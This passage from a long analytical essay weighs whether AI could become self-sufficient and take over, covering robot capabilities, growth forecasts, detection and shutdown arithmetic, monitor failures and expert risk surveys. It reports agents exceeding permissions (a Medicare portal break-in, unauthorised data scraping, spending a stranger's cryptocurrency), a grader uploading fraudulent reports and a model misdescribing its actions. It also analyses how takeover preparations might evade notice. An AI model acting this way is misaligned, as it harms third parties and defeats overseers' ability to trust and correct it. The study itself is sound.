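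Lee's caution comes from years of reporting on robots. In about 2020 he visited a university where Starship, a robotics company, was delivering lunches with a robot he calls a box on wheels, which travels at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since no breakthrough was missing, but he suspects some mixture of repairs, human labor and thin profits. Starship's slow growth shows that a working machine can take a long time to spread, though one company is weak evidence about an industry with far more money behind it.

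### Bad bodies or bad brains

Five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews (2026), but Epoch AI says most industrial robots repeat one programmed task in a controlled setting. A self-sufficient AI would also need machines that could handle unexpected situations. Much of the debate is therefore about humanoid robots, which can in principle use tools, stairs and workplaces designed for people.

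Cotra and Lee agree that the humanoids on sale today are not very useful. Cotra leans toward blaming their brains more than their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes just the right amount of force. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, whereas two robot hands cited by Inference Magazine have 17 and 94 touch sensors. Robot hands are often weak as well. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry only nine, and the Shadow hand, sold as the most advanced of its kind, only four.

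Training robots to use their hands is another difficulty. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Fortune (2026) that AI has learned from large collections of speech and images but that "we do not have such a tradition for touch data." Videos don't record how hard the fingers press, and Brooks objects to companies that train humanoids on videos of people at work and assume that dexterity will follow.

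However, robots may not need hands like ours. Self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for having cameras that are worse than human eyes, and a robot hand could likewise combine several kinds of sensor. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them, for example with bigger knobs.

Putting a person in control of a robot is one way to tell whether its body or its AI is limiting it. A reader of the Inference Magazine article argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a truly capable AI should do at least as well with existing robots. In April 2026, Reuters reporters visited a training center in southern China, where they watched a dozen trainers use headsets and hand controllers to guide humanoids through sorting crates, packing noodles and making coffee.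 According to their report, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one in 50.

So these robots were slow and awkward even when people controlled them, although the headsets and controllers may be partly at fault. The industry executives and researchers who spoke to Reuters mostly blamed the robots' intelligence. They consider the Chinese hardware excellent, but the machines struggle whenever a task isn't routine. Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company, described much of what the public sees as "dancing disguised as working." Cotra therefore seems right about the main obstacle in 2026, but better software alone would not make these robots' hands as capable as human hands.

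The newest robots run on general-purpose models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, so programmers don't have to write out every motion. Some companies are adding components that predict what will happen next. These robots do well on narrow jobs. Separating two pieces of slippery fabric is hard for a robot because too much force distorts the cloth and too little lets it slip, but People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots made by the company Aitu already handle fabric in Chinese garment factories. Such successes show that engineers can solve hard tasks one by one with patient work. In a world without people, robots would also face tasks that nobody had prepared them for.

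### Robots that wear out

Lee's second doubt is about repair. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. One of the best-documented tests so far used a robot made by the American company Figure. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that it spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, moving more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours of operation. This was real factory work, at about 72 parts an hour, but a person working full time would reach 1,250 hours in about 31 weeks. The numbers also come from Figure itself.

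Batteries also limit how long humanoid robots can work. EMSNow's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?* cites the consultancy Bain's figure of at most two hours per charge. Joints wear out too. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, reports that the company Reflex Robotics is trying to make joints that last for 20 million bends. A joint that bent every two seconds, day and night, would reach that number in about 15 months.

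How much this matters depends on how many robots the AI needs. To keep a constant number at work, it has to replace them at a yearly rate of

number of robots / lifetime in years.

Ten million robots would require two million replacements a year if each lasted five years, and 520 million if each lasted only a week. With just 1,000 robots, even a one-week lifetime would require only 52,000 replacements a year, about as many humanoids as the world is likely to produce in 2026. Lee similarly argues in the debate that an AI could put up with bodies that broke down every week if it needed only a thousand, but he thinks it would need tens of millions.

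### What chip makers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know particular things, such as which settings one machine needs to prevent one problem. Lee expects that other industries also depend on knowledge that isn't in their manuals.

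Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wonders whether replacing a factory's staff would save much more than their salaries. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, so anything that helps build factories faster is worth a great deal. This argument is convincing for TSMC but less so for the thousands of firms that supply its chemicals, valves and replacement parts, which would gain far less money from automating any one task. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those tasks.

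The experiment bottleneck is a problem for her second answer, because a mistake that shows up only in a finished chip takes about three months to discover. An AI could try many settings at once, but it would be using up its existing hardware while it learned.

Lee and Cotra are both guessing about how automated chip factories already are, though chipmaking is the industry that matters most to their forecasts. In the most modern plants, overhead vehicles carry wafers from machine to machine, and Lee assumes that most of the remaining work is fixing things that go wrong. Yet TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. Lee says he doesn't know the industry well enough for a strong opinion, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain from mine to data center, listing what people and machines do at each step.

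### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do nearly everything if somebody brings it the parts. Automating the last 1% may cost more than it saves, so companies could stop being able to profit from further automation just before AI no longer needs people. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would have a reason to automate the rest anyway, but it would have to find the money and justify the spending.

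Figures from a car factory show why even a small share of failures matters. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoids succeed 98% of the time at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, one percentage point below people, and 90% of the time at sorting covers and bins. At 1,000 operations a day, a 98% success rate means 20 failures. If robots could fix nine out of ten of those, two would remain, which a person on call could easily handle. With no people left, faults that no robot can fix would pile up until something essential stopped.

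Self-driving cars are Lee's main example. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Lee says the technology now basically works, though he expects years to pass before most taxis are driverless. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in December 2025 it recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses, though it said nobody had been hurt.

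A system can evidently be much safer than people on average and still misjudge a scene that almost any driver would understand. The example also shows how far a technology can advance in ten years, the length of Cotra's forecast. The recall reflects how safe a car has to be around children. In a world without people, vehicles could crash quite often as long as other machines could clear the road.

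### How many people would be enough

AI would become self-sufficient when the number of people it needs fell to zero. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to track that number, because the danger could change long before it reached zero. If Lee is right that automation stops at 99%, the number could still fall from 20 million to 200,000, unless production grew at the same time.

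The workers might not need much skill either. Cotra imagines people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras, doing what an AI tells them. Lee thinks a society could run this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

An AI that needs tens of millions of workers also needs a functioning economy, including the families, farms and hospitals that keep those workers alive. It can't kill most people, and a widespread refusal to work would cripple it. If it needs only a few thousand workers, it could kill nearly everyone and rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen its side. If one person in 100,000 would serve such an AI willingly, it would have 80,000 willing workers out of a population of 8 billion.

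| People the AI needs | Share of humanity | Jobs that 80,000 willing helpers could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 400 | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | All of them, eight times over |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | All of them, 80 times over |

The share of willing helpers is invented, and finding them without alerting anyone would be hard. But the table shows that the protection is much weaker at 10,000 workers than at a million. Humanity would not strictly be extinct while the last workers lived, but they would be working for an AI that was trying to replace them.

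Lee doesn't think thousands would be enough, because somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and fell trees, and these jobs are spread over the whole world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, the person who does the last 1% of the work has to be at that mine. This is a good argument about the present economy, which makes millions of different products. An AI that only had to sustain itself could drop most of them, and nobody has worked out how few it would still need.

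### How fast robots could multiply

If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in one year and double their output every year, they will be making more than 100 million a year after about 14 years. If output triples every year instead, that will take about nine years.

Actual production has already passed that starting point. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 new humanoids in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). The firm also counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 and expects over 50,000 for the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Nobody knows the exact numbers, and estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

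If annual output of humanoid robots starts at 50,000 in 2026, it would pass 100 million in 2037 if it doubled each year and in 2033 if it tripled. Market researchers expect it to nearly double each year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year. At that rate, output would pass 100 million in 2038.

These dates are much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's median, and Lee says that a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. But according to Counterpoint Research (2026), more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Only 13%, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing. Demand for those first three uses will run out long before it reaches 100 million robots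 a year. The calculation can serve as a forecast only once robots do ordinary work well enough to be worth their cost, and Lee's 10 to 20 years start only when somebody has built such a robot.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, describes three stages that could follow if robots became good enough to build more robots. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in Cotra's picture of cameras and earpieces or in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. Better workers, better organization and a shift from office jobs to manual ones might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots run factories that make robots and more factories. In the third, very small machines do the building, because smaller machines can copy themselves faster.

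Forethought estimates that at the start of the second stage, the number of robots would double in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One of Forethought's two methods is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories are expensive and slow to build, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labor might shorten it again to about one year.

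Growth could then speed up, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Going from 50,000 robots to 100 million takes about 11 doublings. That would take 11 years at a steady one doubling a year, or about five and a half if the growth rate doubled after every third doubling. Forethought suggests that, at the fastest, the number of robots could double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

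Forethought presents the note as rough, and its answer is less certain than "about a year" suggests. In an appendix, Forethought concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years." If doublings kept taking three years each, 11 of them would take 33 years, which is closer to Lee's estimate than to Cotra's. Forethought also assumes that AI can already control robots as well as we control our bodies, which isn't true of humanoid robots in 2026. And if one kind of machine or material didn't get cheaper with experience, it could delay all the rest.

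### Machines as small as bacteria

An AI might not need robots of this kind. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her original post she pictures AIs eventually running inside something like bacteria, which multiply within hours and are made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI with such machines could do without mines, chip factories and power plants, and without the people who work in them.

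Lee points out that human bodies may depend on a different kind of technology from steel and plastic. Airplanes outdo birds in some respects, but we have no idea how to build a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. He thinks enough clever AIs would probably find a way to manage without people, but they might need decades.

To replace human industry, the tiny machines would have to do more than copy themselves. They would also have to do the AI's computing or build larger machines that could. Forethought doubts that anything as simple as a bacterium would be enough, but it sees some evidence that more complex machines could also multiply quickly, because fruit flies have brains and still do.

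Cotra thinks it is hard to show that the probability of this route is very low. With humanoid robots, we can count shipments, measure how long a joint lasts and see whether the trend continues. There is no comparable trend for self-copying machines, and physics doesn't rule them out. We could estimate the probability by listing the discoveries an AI would have to make, but the answer would depend almost entirely on guesses. If there were ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project would have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding, compared with about 11% if each step had an 80% chance.

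Lee gives AI less than a 10% chance of becoming self-sufficient within 20 years by any route, so his probability for this one must also be low. He can reasonably doubt that humanoids will spread quickly, given his experience with sidewalk robots and self-driving cars, but that experience has little bearing on what a superintelligence could discover in a biology laboratory.

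## Whether preparations would be noticed and stopped

A hostile AI that needed robots, laboratories or its own data center would have to get them while people were still in charge. Skeptics argue that preparations on this scale would be visible and that machines can be switched off. They add that defenders would have AI too, and that no single system would stay ahead of its rivals for long. Any one of these might stop a takeover if it worked in time.

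### How long people would have

Kaveh doubts that anyone could hide the logistics of a worldwide attack, and arithmetic supports his view. If a plan takes 100 steps and each has a 5% chance of prompting an investigation, the chance that nobody investigates is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the chance per step is 1%, that figure rises to about 37%. This assumes that the chance of detection at each step is independent of the others. But if one respectable company places all 100 orders, an inspector who is satisfied with the first may not check the rest.

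People also have to understand what they have noticed and act on it before the plan is complete. Let T be the length of the preparations, R the time people need to respond, and m the average time before someone recognizes the danger. If recognition is equally likely in any month, the chance of stopping the plan is

1 − e^(−(T − R)/m)

when T is longer than R, and zero otherwise. The table assumes that recognition takes six months on average.

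| Length of the preparations | Chance of stopping them if the response takes three months | If the response takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 97% | 98% |
| 12 months | 78% | 84% |
| 6 months | 39% | 57% |
| 3 months | 0% | 28% |

The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much the chance of stopping a takeover depends on its speed. If a takeover needed decades, as Lee expects, people would almost certainly recognize it in time. Openness also matters because it affects m, the average time to recognition. If most of the work happened inside one secretive company and m rose to 24 months, the chance of stopping a 12-month plan with a three-month response would fall from 78% to 31%.

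Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people can go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together. In his scenario, most of the AIs behave well while they wait for such a chance. A few cause trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using AI.

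The comparison with rebels fits hidden intentions better than hidden factories, because rebels who need weapons often get caught collecting them. But an AI might not have to hide its factories. In the scenario *AI 2027*, robot factories are built in plain view, and people assume they are just part of economic growth. Satellites and inspectors can find a factory much more easily than they can find out what the AI advising its managers wants to use it for.

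### Switching the machines off

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to shut down the main data centers would make a takeover harder. But he expects that by then AIs will work throughout the economy, taking part in companies' main decisions and perhaps operating cars, robots and military drones. Shutting them down would also stop whatever depended on them.

A shutdown is worthwhile when pL is greater than c, where p is the probability that the suspicion behind it is correct, L is the loss it would prevent if so, and c is its cost. If a shutdown costs $100 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion, society should act once the probability exceeds 1%. A company that could lose at most its own value of $1 trillion, and had to pay the whole cost, would wait until the probability exceeded 10%. Greater dependence on AI raises c, so decision-makers will demand stronger evidence before acting.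 Preventing extinction would justify almost any cost, but decision-makers will accept that cost only if they take the possibility of extinction seriously.

This reply to the objection is stronger if AI advances slowly, because dependence takes years to build up. If a system leaped ahead within months, society could still manage without it. Slow progress gives people more time to notice a problem, but in that time they can also become too dependent on AI to do anything about it. They can stay able to act by keeping human operators and manual controls, as Lee recommends, and they are more likely to pay for these if they can see what the systems can do.

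Stopping an AI also requires an off switch that works. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an off switch failed at OpenAI in September.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, gives the best-known version of the claim that defenders will have AI too. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In simplified form, it runs:

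1. An AI that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart as it is.
2. The assistants will block the manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
3. Technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, which then lead to new threats and new countermeasures.
4. Breakthroughs in AI spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gets a decisive advantage that lasts.
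5. Therefore, people overstate the catastrophic risks, and gradual development with countermeasures can manage them.

Such assistants could make it much harder to recruit accomplices. In the earlier example, a hostile AI could expect to recruit 0.01 accomplices before the first report. If assistants blocked nine approaches out of ten and reported each one, that number would fall to about 0.00001. Most of this improvement comes from the reports, so it depends on someone reading them. The assistants would also do little to stop the AI from hiring someone for an innocent errand at a fair wage, because nothing in the message would be manipulative.

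The first two premises require an assistant that is as capable as the attacker and doesn't share its faults. Suppose ten AI monitors each miss an attack 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss one attack in 10 billion. But if there is a 1% chance that they all have the same blind spot, they all miss about one in 100, and adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps. The two AIs that ran Anthropic's shop had this problem on a small scale.

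OpenAI has had trouble with AIs that check other AIs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The AI that graded its work marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. In another case, on October 6, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Bengio suspects that earlier graders failed to detect cheating and so rewarded it, which would make cheating more likely in later training. If he is right, graders that miss cheating can help produce the AIs that defenders later have to stop. However, the grader in the hospital case was scoring a research task, and a monitor built to look for break-ins might do better.

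Different kinds of monitor are easier to obtain when progress is slow and open, because many companies can build their own models and outsiders can look for faults in each. If one company's AI improved very quickly in private, the only monitors capable of understanding it might be its immediate predecessors or copies of itself.

Karnofsky objects more generally to relying on a balance of power among AIs, because it would not protect people if the AIs on every side cooperated against them. This again depends on whether models from rival companies would act together, which is doubtful.

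### How long a lead has to last

Kapoor and Narayanan observe that rivals can match the leading models within months, which is consistent with LeCun's fourth premise. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the leader can do in those months. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leader would still need time to turn a better model into power over physical things.

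The third premise is true of computer viruses and junk mail, but people could recover from both and try again. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

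Software doesn't have to be perfect if people catch each serious fault before the damage becomes permanent. Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable and about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. If progress is gradual, small failures, of which there were plenty in 2026, should come first and give people a chance to learn from them.

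### How quickly people noticed in 2026

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

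| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | August 12 at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | September 10 | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in its system | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About September 19 | 92 |

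OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The agent left traces, and OpenAI found them among billions of test and training runs, which supports the view that people would notice a takeover. But an attacker would have had nearly three months before its victim heard anything, which supports those who fear one. Such delays can be partly reduced. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a monitoring system that OpenAI has since introduced, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

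An instant alert would have saved at most 54 of the 92 days. The other 38 days passed while OpenAI and Australian officials decided what to do or waited for someone to read a message. Staff also have to sort real alerts from false ones, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms in a billion runs.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Forlini reports that most happened in May or June, and that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. For example, an agent spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet in June, and OpenAI found out in September. The delays may be getting shorter, since a case from October 6 was listed within ten days. But nobody can tell from the list how many cases remain undiscovered. The same is true of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader catalogue of 44 cases in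 which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

Finding a problem also doesn't help outsiders if the finder doesn't disclose it. In September, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), people had made about 20 edits there in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behavior. Less than two weeks later, it published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework.

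None of these incidents approached a catastrophe. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept any access to the system. The agents in the Medicare, hospital and cryptocurrency cases exceeded their permissions while trying to complete assigned tasks. Preparations for a takeover would probably leave much larger traces, but a system making them would have more reason to hide them. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how slowly companies and governments responded in 2026 than of whether they would miss a real attempt.

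### Whether companies would stop in time

Companies do sometimes stop. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The company paused again in September, after agents had probed government websites.

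On September 28 OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

These decisions are good evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed with the company's growth. But pausing a training run only delays a future product, while shutting down a system that customers already use would cost much more. Outsiders also can't check the reasons for these decisions. 刘 quotes people who wondered whether the August pause was marketing,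 or whether "safety" might become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may likewise show that testing works, that the company built a model it could not trust, or both. The test results justified caution, but a good result would have been less informative, because recent models more often recognize that they are being tested. By November Epoch AI was trying out the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision caused a delay of only weeks.

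The newest warning comes from inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources, who say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources describe these models as far more powerful than the public ones, and as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. The report is not a survey, so it doesn't measure what share of employees agree.

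Staff are raising the alarm before release, which supports the view that people would notice. But some of them fear executives will put profits first, in which case noticing might change nothing. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

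Employees are also debating whether to keep the strongest future models inside the companies. This would protect the public from some dangers, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping the models internal would also undermine LeCun's argument, because people outside the companies would have to defend themselves with weaker assistants and would know less about what they were defending against.

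## What experts and forecasters believe, and why they differ

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the danger from AI that range from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy). These numbers aren't directly comparable, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include permanent disempowerment. The range of estimates also depends heavily on who chose to answer.

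### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. The participants, all volunteers, made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams, but few changed their minds. They estimated the chance of human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and of a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

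The last column of the table gives the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median, which is a rough value for the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction.

| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The AI experts thought extinction nearly eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Most of that gap comes from the chance of a catastrophe, where the groups differ by a factor of 5.6. They differ by only a factor of 1.4 on the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Someone who thought AI could do great harm but could never cause extinction would put a tiny number in the last column, and neither group did. The superforecasters' low figure for extinction therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from confidence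 that some people would survive a catastrophe. However, dividing medians is crude, and some superforecasters may have doubted that AI could cause even the catastrophe.

Individual estimates also varied very widely around the medians. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

### AI researchers in 2023

The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One version of the question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer among the 1,321 people who answered it was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

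Other respondents were asked about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. A third group was asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was again 5%. Most researchers probably had no settled number in mind, so the wording influenced their answers.

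Only about 15% of the people invited to take the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* took part. The paper found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but within each group worried people may still have been more likely to reply. In the most extreme case, where everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 2.4%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers.

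Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. It also describes subsequent headlines announcing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which the researchers had not said. Someone who considers extinction impossible could still answer 5% for disempowerment alone, so the answer is only an upper limit on that person's estimate for extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the same mistake when it reports the mean from the 100-year version of the question, 14.4%, as "extinction risk".

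### People who already worry

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100." Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

This question combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, and doesn't mention AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and attributed most of its probability to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not have counted a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still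 had a major influence on it.

People who spend their careers on existential risk have usually concluded that the risk is high, so we can't infer from their average estimate what a neutral expert would think. A critic of the survey added that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had then recommended memos arguing for some of those views. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

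Estimates can be higher still depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their average was about three times that of the researchers who build AI, a difference that reflects who attends such events more than how dangerous AI is.

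| Who answered | When | What they estimated | How they came to answer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Volunteered for a tournament | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts | 2022 | The same | Volunteered for a tournament | 3% | – |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, no date | About 15% of those invited | 5% | 16.2% |
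| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Attended, and agreed to publication | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | Published 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | Came to the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

Some newer surveys ask about something other than extinction. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because of job losses or cyberattacks rather than extinction. In a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, charted by Axios, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is high for such a short period, but catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction.

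### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It got even more attention when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high."

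Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and others, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents this as support for a warning about extinction, but people could lose control and still survive.

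Christiano's older estimates show how much the definition of "doom" matters. Lists of "doom" figures give him 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die in those ten years at 20%, with nearly half of that coming from causes other than a takeover.

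Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also estimates takeover and extinction separately. He puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction.

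Staff at AI companies know things outsiders don't, including how unreleased models behave. But people who join safety teams probably believed in the danger beforehand, and working with a model does not show how hard it would be to reach the last survivors. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess."

### What the two sides disagree about

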